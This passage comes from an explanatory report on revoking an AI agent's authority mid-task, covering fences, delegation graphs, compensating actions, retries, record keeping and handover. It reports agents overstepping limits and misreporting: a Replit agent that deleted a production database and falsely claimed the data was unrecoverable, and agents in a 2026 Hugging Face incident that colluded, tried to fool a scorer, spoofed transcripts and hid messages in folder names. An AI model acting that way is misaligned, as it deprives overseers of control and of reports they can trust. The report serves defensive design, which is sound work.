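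Because the requirement is this strict, the company may never get its certificate if a service goes offline for good, even if nothing is wrong. The company can still act on an indeterminate verdict, for example by cutting the service's connection to the company's systems, but it can't call the result a confirmed stop.

### What the 17 tests covered

Zhu and Wang wrote a program that follows the procedure and ran 17 test cases. All 17 came out as they had predicted.

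| Situation | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | The late effect went through despite the receipt |
| Authority retired, no fence | 1 | The late effect went through; not quiescent |
| Authority retired, fence installed | 2 | The fence refused the late effect; quiescent |
| Restart after the fence, or a program with outdated information | 2 | The fence refused the late effect; quiescent |
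| Task moved to another valid approval | 1 | The task continued under that approval; quiescent |
| Service that can't report its state, or missing fence | 2 | Indeterminate |
| Two effects accepted before the fence | 1 | Both received receipts; quiescent |
| Open task or message in transit | 2 | Not quiescent |
| Repeated and conflicting requests for a certificate | 1 | The exact repeat got the same certificate; the program refused the others |
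| Task that needs two approvals but shows one | 1 | Refused |
| Evidence citing an unregistered message | 1 | Refused |
| Attempt to reopen a finished message | 1 | Refused |

The first three rows are the most informative cases. In each, the same late effect was already scheduled before anyone intervened, and only the fence stopped it. Cancelling and retiring the authority both failed. So if a company updates its central records but changes nothing at the services where effects occur, it prevents new delegations but doesn't stop work already under way.

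The suite is small and artificial. Everything ran locally, and the "effects" were entries in a file, with no real mail service, scheduler or cloud provider. The authors also chose the cases and predicted the outcomes. A second program they wrote separately agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 records they had deliberately falsified. This is good evidence that the program follows its own rules, but it doesn't show that real providers could supply the fences and receipts the procedure needs.

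Zhu and Wang rely on a mathematical proof for the general claim, but the proof holds only if the frozen list is complete, every effect passes through a fence, and the services report truthfully. The first two requirements amount to Khan's condition applied across several organisations, where they will be harder to meet because the company can't inspect a provider's systems.

### Agents that also work for someone else

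Suppose the second agent in the migration also sends invoices for the accounts department, which approved that task separately. The invoices should continue after the revocation.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, work out which agents should lose their authority when someone withdraws a single delegation. They draw the delegations as a graph, with an arrow from each party that grants authority to each agent that receives it. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken chain of arrows leads to it from a trusted starting point. If *G* is the graph, *e* the withdrawn delegation and reach(*G*) the set of agents that such a chain can reach, the agents that lose their authority are

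*T*(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*}).

In words, these are the agents that had a chain before the withdrawal and have none after it.

Simpler methods can revoke too much or too little. One common method revokes the agent that received the delegation and everything below it. If agents A and B have both delegated to C, and A withdraws its delegation, this method stops C even though B's delegation is still valid. Another method traces delegations only through one organisation's records. If C had its authority only from A and had passed work to an agent at another company, this method would stop C but miss the other agent.

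Liu and colleagues tested VERA on records of LangGraph workflows that they had set up themselves. In all 320 cases where a shared agent had a second valid source of authority, VERA preserved the agent's authority, while the method that revokes everything below a withdrawn delegation removed it. These results follow almost directly from how the two methods are defined, so the tests mainly show that the software works. They can't show how often companies share agents in this way.

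The paper's warning about withdrawing several delegations at once is probably more useful in practice. If A and B both withdraw their delegations to C and the software checks each withdrawal separately, each check shows that C still has authority from the other. C then keeps working with no valid authority. In nearly 40,000 randomly generated combinations, combining the separate results missed at least one agent about 21% of the time. A company revoking many delegations after a break-in should calculate the result for all of them together.

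VERA assumes that one valid delegation is enough. If a task needs approval from both A and B, losing either approval should stop it, so the formula would have to change. VERA also doesn't deliver the revocation to the gateways, so it doesn't help when a receiver stores a revocation and never passes it on.

It also determines only whether an agent keeps its authority, and a shared agent may still have tasks from the revoked mission in its queue. Under Zhu and Wang's *rebind* rule, such a task can continue only if it moves to another approval that is valid now and sufficient without the retired one. The system must make a new authorisation decision, the remaining work must stay exactly the same, and its effects must not widen. Subtasks don't move automatically with their parent task.

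Without such a rule, an agent could continue revoked work by citing another approval it has. The second agent can keep sending invoices, but it can't use the accounts department's approval to send the migration emails, because that approval never covered them.

### The email agent and the 18:00 deletion

Suppose the company follows this procedure at 14:00. The ledger retires the approval for the migration and freezes a list that includes both databases, the second agent, the mail service, the scheduler and the hosting company. An instruction from the first agent to email another 5,000 customers is in transit at that moment.

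The mail service puts up its fence four seconds later and refuses every migration email after that. During those four seconds, it accepts one more batch from the second agent. Those customers will get their emails, and the mail service issues a receipt for the batch. The second agent's system must also either refuse the instruction still in transit or accept it and close the resulting task. Until then, the verdict is "not quiescent".

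If an outside provider runs the mail service and offers neither a fence nor a way to check pending emails, the best verdict the company can reach is "indeterminate". The company can cut the second agent's connection to the service, which stops new batches but also stops the invoices if they use the same connection. Even then, the company won't know whether the service is holding emails for later delivery.

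Whether revocation can still stop the deletion depends on where the last authority check happens. If the old database checks the approval when the delete command arrives, the deletion doesn't pass its commitment point until 18:00. A fence at the database will block it, even if everyone has forgotten about the job.

But the scheduler may have made the only check when it accepted the job at noon. Under Zhu and Wang's definitions, the deletion then counts as work accepted before the fence. It gets a receipt, and the verdict at 14:10 could be "quiescent" even though the deletion is still due at 18:00. The certificate would be correct, because the retired approval can't authorise anything new, but the company could still lose 400,000 records unless somebody reads the receipts and cancels the job. Putting the check at the database is safer, because a fence there works even if nobody reads the receipts.

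Fences also block cleanup. The database rejects the first agent's request to release its lock, just as it rejects further copying, because both fall under the retired approval. SoundGate would likewise reject a cleanup request submitted as part of the cancelled run. Residual actions therefore need separate authority. The company could issue a new approval that covers only releasing this lock and cancelling this job, or an administrator could do both under her existing authority. Either way, the company can put up every fence at once without leaving the old authority open for cleanup.

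### What the certificate leaves out

A certificate of quiescence does not prove that the systems are in a safe state. The old database could still be locked, because a lock that the agent took at noon needs no new authorisation to stay in place. The rental charges could continue under the hosting contract. Programs may also still be running, either for other missions or unable to have any effect.

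The procedure doesn't undo anything, so the 600,000 copies stay on the new server and the emails stay in customers' inboxes. Zhu and Wang treat reversing such effects as separate work that needs its own approval. The procedure also can't make an agent forget data it has already read, and it doesn't cover physical consequences that no listed service controls.

The certificate also doesn't cover services missing from the frozen list. If the first agent had opened an account with a second mail provider and nobody had registered it, that account could keep sending emails while the company held a valid certificate. The certificate's coverage therefore depends on how much the company knows about what its agent could reach, and the company has to find this out while the mission is running.

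## Whether to finish, undo or leave a half-done step

Once the fences are up, whoever has authority for the cleanup must decide what to do with each piece of unfinished work. A mission consists of steps, such as taking a lock, copying one batch of records or sending one email. If revocation catches a step midway, there are three options:

- **Finish it:** carry out the rest of that step, then stop.
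- **Undo it:** reverse what has already happened or, if that is impossible, offset it.
- **Leave it:** keep things as they are until someone with authority decides.

| | Favours finishing | Favours undoing | Favours leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment point | The step has passed it, but only part of the effect has happened | The step has not reached it, or a reliable reversal exists | The step will not reach it soon |
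| Reversibility | Nobody can restore the earlier state | Undoing destroys nothing that anyone may need | Finishing and undoing are both hard to reverse |
| Harm from delay | The half-done state is doing damage | The half-done state is doing damage | Waiting costs little |
| Time for a person to decide | Too little | Too little | Enough |

If a person can decide in time, leaving the step half-done is usually best, because it can still be finished or undone later. The time available depends partly on how the company set up the agent. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 reported incidents and found that what people can stop or undo depends on how much the agent completes between the points where a person is involved. In one case from July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company founder's production database during a freeze on changes,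 and the founder learned of it only afterwards.

Finishing is the right choice less often. Suppose an agent is replacing the password that ten servers use to reach each other, and its authority ends after it has updated six of them and destroyed the old password. The updated servers can't reach the other four, and nobody can restore the old password, so someone should finish the update. This doesn't justify starting the next item on the agent's list, though an agent could use "finishing the step" as a pretext for that.

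### Sagas and compensating actions

In the 1980s, database researchers worked out a method for undoing part of a long task. A database *transaction* is a group of operations that the database carries out either completely or not at all. To guarantee this, the database usually locks the records involved until the transaction ends, so a transaction that runs for hours can keep others that need those records waiting. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting such a task into a series of short transactions, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, which they called a *saga*. Each transaction releases its locks when it finishes.

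The programmer also supplies a compensating transaction, *C*ᵢ, for each step that the system might have to reverse. The system then guarantees one of two sequences:

- *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ, if the saga completes;
- *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁, if it stops after step *j*.

If a customer booking seats on three flights cancels during the third booking, the database can discard the third transaction by restoring the values from before it began, because no other transaction has used its changes. The first two bookings are complete, so the system has to compensate for them, starting with the second.

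A compensating transaction reverses the step's own change and keeps any changes others have made since. If the first flight had 40 reservations before this customer booked, and two other people have booked since, it now has 43. The compensating transaction has to subtract one, leaving 42. Writing back the original 40 would erase the other two people's reservations.

Garcia-Molina and Salem prefer the first sequence, in which the saga completes. In what they call *forward recovery*, the system can often restart from a saved point after a crash and run the missing steps. Revocation rules this out for the mission as a whole, because the principal has stopped those steps. Forward recovery may still be right for a single step, as with the ten servers.

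A compensating transaction can also fail, for instance because of a bug or a missing file. The system can then neither complete the saga nor abort it. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest having alternative code ready or asking a programmer to repair the transaction by hand. They point out that a slow repair does little harm to others because the saga holds no locks during it. The migration agent does hold a lock, so someone should release it before any lengthy repair.

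Their system also stores the compensating code and the details it needs where a crash can't destroy them. This matters even more with a revoked agent, because if only the agent knows how to reverse a step, the company has to rely on it. According to *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), when an agent built with a framework such as LangGraph is prompted to recover, it tries to work out what to undo from its context and tool descriptions. *POLAR* (2026) describes an alternative, SagaLLM, which generates the compensating actions when it constructs the workflow and runs them in reverse order after a failure. That seems safer for revocation, because someone can check the actions before the agent starts.

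### Why a refund does not restore the earlier state

A compensating action is a new action with its own effects. If an agent charges a customer twice and refunds one payment, the account balance may end up correct, but the customer was without the money in the meantime and may have missed another payment because of it. For this reason, *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), a study of agents that repeat requests, counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

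Messages are harder to reverse. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest compensating for a letter by sending a second one that explains the problem. In the migration, this would mean emailing customers to say that the move is cancelled. Some would read only one of the two emails, and others might mistake contradictory messages about their data for a scam. The correction can wait for a person to word it if the first email only announced the move, but it is urgent if that email told customers to do something by tonight.

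Some acts have no compensation at all. Garcia-Molina and Salem's example is firing a missile.

There is little research on how well agents compensate, especially after losing their authority. *UndoBench* (2026), which tests how agents recover from faults, lists faults during compensation among the cases it leaves unstudied. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remembering over long periods, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back changes. None measured how well a system reverses the outside effects of an agent's tools after the agent's authority has lapsed. A company shouldn't assume that an undo function will work after revocation just because it works after an ordinary error.

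### Plans that can be aborted midway

An agent can make stopping easier by planning for it. In *Abortable plans*, a 2016 wiki page on AI alignment, Yudkowsky imagines an AI painting a car pink with tiny self-copying machines. A shutdown button turns off the AI, but the machines may carry on. An abort button also makes the machines and all their copies destroy themselves, with very little further action by the AI. This works only if the AI built the machines to respond to the button.

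A plan is *abortable* in this sense if people can switch it at any time to having little further effect. Aborting a plan doesn't undo the work already done. When someone presses the abort button, the machines disappear, but half the car may stay pink. Stripping off the paint would be a new job and could damage the car.

Some recent software for agents applies a similar idea to everyday tasks. *Atomix* (2026) holds back irreversible effects until a group of operations is ready to commit together. If the group aborts, it discards the effects it hasn't released and, where possible, compensates for the reversible ones it has. *Cordon* (2026) also holds back outside effects and checks the whole sequence before releasing them. Both move the commitment point later, so a revocation is more likely to arrive before it. If the migration had held its emails until the copying was complete, the company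 could have deleted them at 14:00 and no customer would have heard of the move.

Garcia-Molina and Salem recommend that a program moving money between accounts record it in the database as funds in transit. If the program keeps track of the withdrawn amount only in its own memory, the money is missing from the database until it is paid into the second account. With the record, someone else can return or deliver the money if the program stops for good.

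### When an agent undoes too much

Telling a revoked agent to leave the world as little changed as possible can make it cancel the good results of its work. Alignment researchers found this problem when studying such instructions, and they call it *offsetting*.

Arbital's *Low impact*, a longer page from the same wiki, considers an AI that receives a penalty for the changes it makes. If *π*₀ is the policy of doing nothing and *π* is the policy the AI is considering, then

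penalty(*π*) ∝ E[distance(outcome under *π*, outcome under *π*₀)].

The penalty grows with the expected difference between what happens if the AI acts and what would have happened if it had done nothing. Suppose an AI with this penalty has to cure cancer. A cure lowers the death rate, which counts as a large change, so the AI could reduce its penalty by causing as many deaths in some other way as the cure prevents.

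The obvious repair is a *stepwise* penalty, which compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on, so the AI gains nothing by reversing what it did earlier. But then it has no reason to reverse its mistakes either. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) illustrates this with two examples. An agent whose task was to take a vase off a conveyor belt before it broke shouldn't put it back. But an agent that opened a door on its way to do something else should close it if the wind could now blow in and break a vase. The stepwise penalty gives no incentive to reverse either action.

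The paper suggests going back to the first comparison and relying on the task's own reward to mark which effects the agent should preserve. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) objects that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also make the agent pursue the task's completion and ignore any resulting harm. It concludes that offsetting remains unsolved.

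Both comparisons would give bad results in the migration. Suppose the agent had also corrected 3,000 misspelt addresses in the old database before it began copying. If it tried to restore the world to how it would have been without the mission, it would put the mistakes back and erase the 600,000 copies. If it compared its actions with doing nothing from 14:00 on, the deletion at 18:00 would count as normal because it happens if nobody acts, and cancelling it would count as an impact. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) had already warned that an agent escapes the penalty for any harm that would also occur if it did nothing.

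The company can avoid this without a general measure of impact. It knows what the mission was for, so it can specify which results to keep and which to reverse. For example, it can keep the corrected addresses, which are useful whether or not the data moves.

### Requests with an unknown outcome

Sometimes nobody knows how far a step has got. For example, an agent may send a request and not receive a reply in time. The service may never have acted on the request, may have acted without its reply getting through, or may still be working on it.

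Looking up the result helps in only some of these cases. Li tested nine models on tasks such as charging customers and publishing posts in simulated services. When the service had acted but its reply was lost, the six strongest models almost always checked before retrying, and duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still in progress and took effect 90 seconds later, they duplicated it in 56% of runs. Typically, the agent looked, found nothing and sent the request again, and then both requests took effect.

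Li proves that an agent can't safely decide whether to repeat a request by checking alone, unless there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in progress. If a request will take effect in an hour, every lookup before then gives the same answer as if the request had been lost. An agent that would repeat a lost request after half an hour will therefore repeat the delayed one too.

The usual remedy is an *idempotency key*, a label that the sender attaches to a request so that the service carries it out at most once. In Li's tests, none of the 432 repeated requests that reused their original key created a duplicate. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) accepts only two grounds for repeating a request: a valid original key, or proof that the first attempt has ended, had no effect and can't have one later. A lookup that finds nothing doesn't meet either condition, because the service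 may still be working on the request or its records may be out of date.

These rules are for agents that still have their authority. An idempotency key prevents a second effect, but if the first request was lost, repeating it causes the effect for the first time, after the principal has withdrawn permission. Revocation also removes an active agent's reason to try again, which is that giving up could leave required work undone. The agent should look up the request and record what is known and what isn't, without sending it again.

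Suppose the migration agent asked the hosting company at 13:59 to extend the server rental by a month and got no reply. A lookup at 14:05 finds no order. Someone should record the request as unresolved and ask the hosting company whether it is still pending. If an order appears later, a person can decide whether to cancel it. The agent's own account isn't enough, because agents reported the task as completed in 90% of Li's runs with a duplicate. When agents had no way to look up a result, they usually asked a simulated human operator and duplicated 13% of requests, compared with about 30% when they could look up the result but the request had no key.

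Cleanup requests can also time out, and it is often right to repeat them. If the scheduler doesn't confirm that it has cancelled the deletion, the supervisor program should send the request again, since cancelling the same job twice does no harm. A command to release a lock should name the agent's own lock. If the first release worked and a backup program has since locked the database, a second command that removes any lock it finds would interrupt the backup.

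Where a cleanup request does need a key, the program that takes over must reuse the original. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds each key partly from the agent's identity and the time, so a supervisor program that repeated a refund under its own identity would generate a different key and might pay the customer twice. It is safer for the program to take the key from a record than to let a model choose, because models can pick the wrong one. In tests by Liu, Liu and Lu, one model used the correct key in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt labelled an invalid key "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two other models were right every time.

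### The lock, the copies and the remaining records

In the migration, someone should cancel the deletion before releasing the lock. Otherwise, customers could start updating the old database while it is still due to be deleted at 18:00, and the company could lose their changes as well.

Releasing the lock undoes a step, and it is a good candidate for immediate action because customers are waiting for it and it destroys nothing. But the copies on the new server will start to go out of date as soon as customers change their records. Taking the lock again wouldn't make the two databases match, so if the company resumes the migration, it will have to find and recopy the changed records.

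The 600,000 copies should stay where they are. They do no immediate harm, and keeping them costs only the hourly rental, so a person has time to decide. The agent shouldn't delete them to undo its work, because the deletion can't be reversed if the copies turn out to be needed. However, if the agent copied each batch as a single transaction, the new database can automatically discard any batch that was half written at 14:00.

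Finishing the copy is the hardest of the three options to justify. The old database still holds every record, so the incomplete copy isn't dangerous, and copying the remaining 400,000 records wouldn't repair any damage. The finished copy would also soon be out of date once the lock is off. The agent shouldn't finish the copy just because it might take only another hour.

Some facts would change these choices:

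| Act | Choice at 14:00 | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Release the lock | Do it once the deletion is cancelled | The old database is damaged, or investigators need it unchanged |
| Delete the 600,000 copies | Leave them | The new server was never allowed to hold customer data; block access to it at once and let a person decide on deletion |
| Copy the other 400,000 records | Don't | The old database is about to fail and there is no backup |

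If the old database is failing, copying the remaining records could save them. But that would serve a different purpose from the migration, so it would need a new approval. The approver might prefer an ordinary backup over copying the records to a server that the company may no longer want, or might ask a database administrator, rather than the agent, to make the copy.

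## Which records to keep, and who should write them

Every choice about the lock, the copies and the deletion depends on facts that the company should have somebody check, rather than taking the agent's word for them. A revoked agent's record keeping needs limits too, even though it looks like the safest thing the agent could do, because it requires access to information and somewhere to store it.

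### Four kinds of record

A company that has revoked a mission can draw on four kinds of record:

| Record | Who should write or save it | What it can show | What it can't show alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| System logs: entries that the software around the agent writes automatically | The gateway, scheduler, database and other services | Which requests the agent made, when, and with which credential | Why the agent made them, or what it did by a route that nobody logs |
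| The agent's own account: its reports and answers to questions | The agent | What the agent reports about its work | Whether the report is true |
| Working memory and plans: the text the agent was using, its notes and its written reasoning | A supervisor program, by copying them | What information the agent had and what it was considering | Whether it carried out the plan |
| State of the affected systems: locks, jobs, queues and data | A supervisor program or an administrator | How things stand now | Who caused it, or how things stood earlier |

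The agent's report, the gateway's log and the new server's contents are most useful together. Suppose the agent reports copying 600,000 records and the log contains a command for each, but the server holds only 598,000. The server's contents show the shortfall, which the agent's report alone would not, and the log helps to find the commands that failed.

A detailed log can still omit the point in dispute. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives the example of a tool history that shows an agent sent a message but not which request authorised the recipient. After a revocation, the company has to separate what the agent did with approval from what it did without it. The log should therefore record the time of each action and the approval behind it.

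Shi and DiFranzo also warn that a system might write the explanation for its own actions and check its own work. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents they reviewed, 37 clearly described monitoring or a record of the agent's actions, but only four clearly described an independent check. Companies may have checks they don't publish, so these figures only measure what outsiders can see.

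### What the Replit agent got wrong

In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a production database and wrongly told its user, Jason Lemkin, that he couldn't restore the data by rolling the database back to an earlier version. Lemkin is the founder of the software community SaaStr, and the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to Fortune (2025), the agent admitted that it had run unauthorised commands and ignored an instruction to wait for human approval.

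The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes a 19 July post in which Lemkin wrote that the agent had claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. SFist (2025) reported that Replit later confirmed the recovery and attributed the agent's claim to "hallucination".

The agent reported that it had deleted data, which Replit's chief executive confirmed, but it also said wrongly that nobody could recover the data. Lemkin could only find out that this was wrong by trying to recover it. A user who believed the agent might have spent weeks rebuilding the data by hand, or deleted the backups as useless.

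The day before he reported the successful rollback, Lemkin complained that the agent had been covering up faults with fake data and reports, and lying about a software test.

Most public information about the incident comes from Lemkin's own posts, and one case can't show how often agents misreport damage. But agents in Li's tests also misreported what they had done, usually claiming success even after duplicating an action. An agent's account is useful for deciding where to look, but nobody should take an irreversible step based on it without checking a record the agent didn't write.

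### What the Hugging Face logs established

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 left far better records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the AI testing organisation METR, draws on messages the agents exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning.

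These records let outsiders establish that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The written reasoning also indicated that the agents mainly wanted to learn how their test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and that stealing answers was less important. This motive would have been hard to infer from their actions.

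The agents' reasoning was a poor guide to how the scorer worked. They expected it to check their transcripts for signs of cheating, and they worked hard to hide such signs. As far as the investigators understood, OpenAI had never put that check in place. Working memory can show why an agent did something, but someone has to examine the real system to find out whether the agent's reasons were sound.

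One agent also used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. A reviewer who had only the agent's description would have missed the attack.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Most transcripts were missing a small part, partly because the agents' isolated environments had restarted. In places, more than 7% of the transcripts showed a different command from the one the agent ran, because the agent had made them do so.

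The false entries the investigators found were small and easy to spot. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, describes a command that should have paused but instead immediately returned the word "SPOOFTEST". The investigators never saw an agent alter the logs the transcripts came from, which fits OpenAI's own finding.

The messages are more open to doubt. OpenAI copied them on 20 July, and it says that by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights on the computers that stored them. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents changed or deleted messages, but they can't rule it out. If OpenAI had copied each message to a separate system as soon as an agent posted it, the agents' access would matter much less.

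Incident investigations may need more than records of the agent's behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants them to establish which models took part, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active. When a company revokes an agent's authority, it should therefore save the model version, the agent's instructions, its list of tools and the safeguard settings, because a routine update could change any of these within days.

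### What to capture before anyone deletes anything

Some records disappear much sooner than others, so the order of capture matters:

1. **Working memory and plans.** These may vanish when the agent's program ends. A supervisor program can freeze the process and copy its memory, so the agent doesn't have to keep running.
2. **The state of the affected systems.** Cleanup will change this. Before anyone releases the lock or cancels the deletion, the supervisor should save the lock's identifier, the job's details, the list of waiting emails and the number of records in each database.
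3. **System logs.** These usually last longer, but many services delete old entries automatically. Someone should switch that off and copy the logs to a separate system.
4. **The agent's account.** This can wait, because a person can question the agent later using the saved material, with no access to the company's systems.

Urgent cleanup takes priority over a complete record. In the migration, there is time to save the details of the deletion job before cancelling it at 14:00. If the job were due at 14:01, the supervisor should cancel it first and record the cancellation afterwards. The company can also revoke the agent's token immediately, because it needs only the token's identifier and history as evidence.

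Deletion should wait until someone other than the agent has confirmed that the saved copies are complete and readable. This applies to the rented server as well. If the company ends the rental, it may lose the server's logs along with the 600,000 copies, and then nobody could check which records had arrived.

*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) proposes a wider procedure for withdrawing AI systems. Frimpong uses the term "AI debris" for what a system leaves behind in an organisation, such as altered data, changed routines and harm that nobody has put right. After formally deciding to withdraw a system, the organisation "freezes the decision footprint" by saving the system's outputs, decision logs, alerts and data snapshots, together with a timeline linking decisions to actions. Later steps include checking whether the system contaminated the organisation's data and naming an officer responsible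 for the remaining risks.

Frimpong's comparison of two cases shows why the evidence matters. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool that had learned to mark down applications containing the word "women's". No independent audit or public review followed, so outsiders can't tell whether the tool's ratings continued to influence recruiters. After the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to look for benefit fraud, a parliamentary inquiry found that officials had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Later investigators and victims could use the inquiry's findings.

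The check for contaminated data is useful for smaller missions too. If the migration agent corrected 3,000 addresses before it started copying, the company should mark those entries as the agent's work, so that staff can find the other corrections if one turns out to be wrong.

Frimpong concedes that organisations following his procedure would produce evidence that others could use against them. He expects few to adopt it unless regulators or large customers require it, and he recommends legal protection for those who report failures honestly. A company whose own poor instructions caused the revocation would also be producing evidence against itself, which is a reason to have software save the records automatically.

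### Limits on the agent's own record keeping

Most of these records don't require the agent to do anything. But if the company has merely changed its plans, a short account from the agent could save an administrator an hour of searching. Five limits would keep that permission narrow:

- **Append only.** The agent may add entries but not change earlier ones. If it made a mistake, it adds a correction, and both entries remain. This preserves what the agent reported, though it doesn't make the report true.
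- **Existing data only.** The agent may write down what it already has in its working memory. If it doesn't know how many emails the mail service has sent, it should record that it doesn't know.
- **No new collection.** The agent may not query databases, open files or question other agents to complete its account. Otherwise it could go on reading customer records indefinitely in the name of documentation. The supervisor can look up anything that is missing.
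- **A fixed destination.** The company chooses one place for the record before the mission starts, and the agent can't send it anywhere else. Other agents shouldn't be able to read that place.
- **No power to delete.** The agent may not remove logs, temporary files or its own notes, even to tidy up.

The destination of an agent's records matters because the agent could use a shared log to send messages to other agents that can read it. In the Hugging Face incident, agents communicated through a store for software packages by creating folders whose names contained their messages.

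A limit on time and length is also sensible, because an agent could otherwise keep its access open by writing forever. Software can enforce all these limits by giving the agent only one tool, a function that adds text to a single file. If the company suspects misconduct or an intrusion, it should withhold even that function and rely on the saved copies.

### How a status note can restart the mission

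A note about unfinished work can easily become a set of instructions for finishing it. Suppose the migration agent writes the following at 14:01:

> 600,000 of 1,000,000 records copied. Resume from record 600,001 with the saved script. Leave the 18:00 deletion in place.

Another agent with access to both databases might find this note while looking for outstanding work and complete the migration. The fences might not stop it, because this agent would be using its own approval.

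In a similar case in July 2026, the agent that had set up the agents' message board gave a dossier of its research into cheating to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget. The newer agent took up the project and assigned parts of it to hundreds of others. Wijk and colleagues note that agents may have treated such requests as instructions. Nobody had revoked the first agent's authority, so the case doesn't directly test revocation, but it shows that notes can let a different agent continue a project.

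In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of agents that learn from their own experience, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) distinguish permission to store information from that information's authority to influence later actions. They warn that an observation can turn into evidence, then an instruction, and eventually a rule that other parts of the system follow. A company can therefore allow the agent to store a status note while forbidding other agents to act on it.

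Separating facts from recommendations makes that easier to enforce:

| Facts, in fixed fields | Recommendations, in a separate document |
|---|---|
| Records copied: 600,000 | Resume from record 600,001 |
| Scheduled job: delete old database, 18:00 | Leave the deletion in place |
| Instruction to second agent: 5,000 emails, in transit | Send the remaining emails today |

The fields for facts should accept only numbers, times, identifiers and statuses from a short list, which leaves little room for text that another model might follow as instructions. Only a person should be able to open the recommendations. The supervisor can fill in most of the facts from the system logs and mark any that come from the agent alone.

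This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because what the agent records can still be false or misleading. If the agent listed the other 400,000 records as "at risk" and omitted that the old database still held them, a reader might finish the copying to save them. The form should not include "at risk" as a status. A successor will need a fuller briefing than these fields provide, but somebody with authority should write it.

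### Log duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act contains three duties to keep logs. They apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, who develop the system | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Providers | Keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
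| 26(6) | Deployers, who use the system | Keep the automatic logs for a period that suits the system's use, and for at least six months |

As of October 2026, none of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays to technical standards and national supervision arrangements. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products covered by EU safety law.

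These duties probably wouldn't apply to the migration agent, because moving a customer database isn't in itself a listed high-risk use. They could well apply to an agent that screens job applicants.

Even a log that complies with the Act may leave out what a company needs after a revocation. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12*, the logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, support monitoring once it is on the market, and let deployers monitor its operation. None of these purposes clearly calls for a list of locks, scheduled jobs or instructions in transit. A company that wants such a list has to ask for it when setting up the agent.

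### When the records contain personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to hold only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it. A complete record of a revoked mission can easily conflict with this. The migration agent's working memory, for example, may contain the names and addresses of customers whose records it was copying at 14:00.

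The AI Act doesn't fully resolve the conflict. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* sets the six-month minimum "unless provided otherwise" in EU or national law, and specifically mentions data protection law. A provider therefore can't assume that the minimum allows it to keep every customer's details for six months. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes these as still under negotiation.

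Shi and DiFranzo recommend limiting each log to a stated purpose, restricting access by role, setting retention periods, and extracting only the evidence a dispute requires. The easiest way to reduce the conflict is to keep personal data out of the log from the start. To show that the agent copied record 412,007, the log needs the record number and the time, but not the customer's address.

Saved working memory is harder to reduce, because nobody knows at first which parts will matter. The company could restrict access to the people investigating the revocation and set a date for reviewing it. If the investigators rule out misconduct and compromise, the company can probably delete most of it, but otherwise it has a much better reason to keep it.

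An append-only log must not prevent lawful deletion. The ban on deleting records applies to the agent, whose conduct they document. A named employee should be able to remove personal data when the retention period ends, and the log should record who removed it, when and why.

The 600,000 copies on the new server are customer data, and the company doesn't need to keep them for months to prove what the agent did. Before deleting them, it can save the list of record numbers and a *checksum*, a short value calculated from the data that would almost certainly change if the data changed. A checksum can't be used to restore the data, so somebody must also confirm before the deletion that the old database is intact. Until the copies are deleted, a customer who asks the company to erase their details may have them in two places, and staff will know to check the new server only if the status record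 lists it.

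## Handing control to a person or a replacement system

A company with good records can find every lock, job and order that a revoked agent left behind, but somebody still has to deal with them. A *handover* transfers control, information and open obligations to a person or system that has its own authority. In the migration, the successor could be a database administrator, the supervisor program or a new agent.

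The handover is complete once the successor meets four conditions:

- It has authority that doesn't depend on the revoked approval.
- It knows the state of the affected systems and which obligations are still open.
- It can act on them, which takes working credentials and enough time.
- It has accepted the job.

Any of these can be missing even when the others are present. An administrator on a flight may have the authority and an accurate report in her inbox, but she can't end the server rental. A colleague may have read the same report without realising that anyone expected him to act on it. Sending a report therefore doesn't complete a handover, and nobody should treat silence as acceptance.

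### Information, control and responsibility

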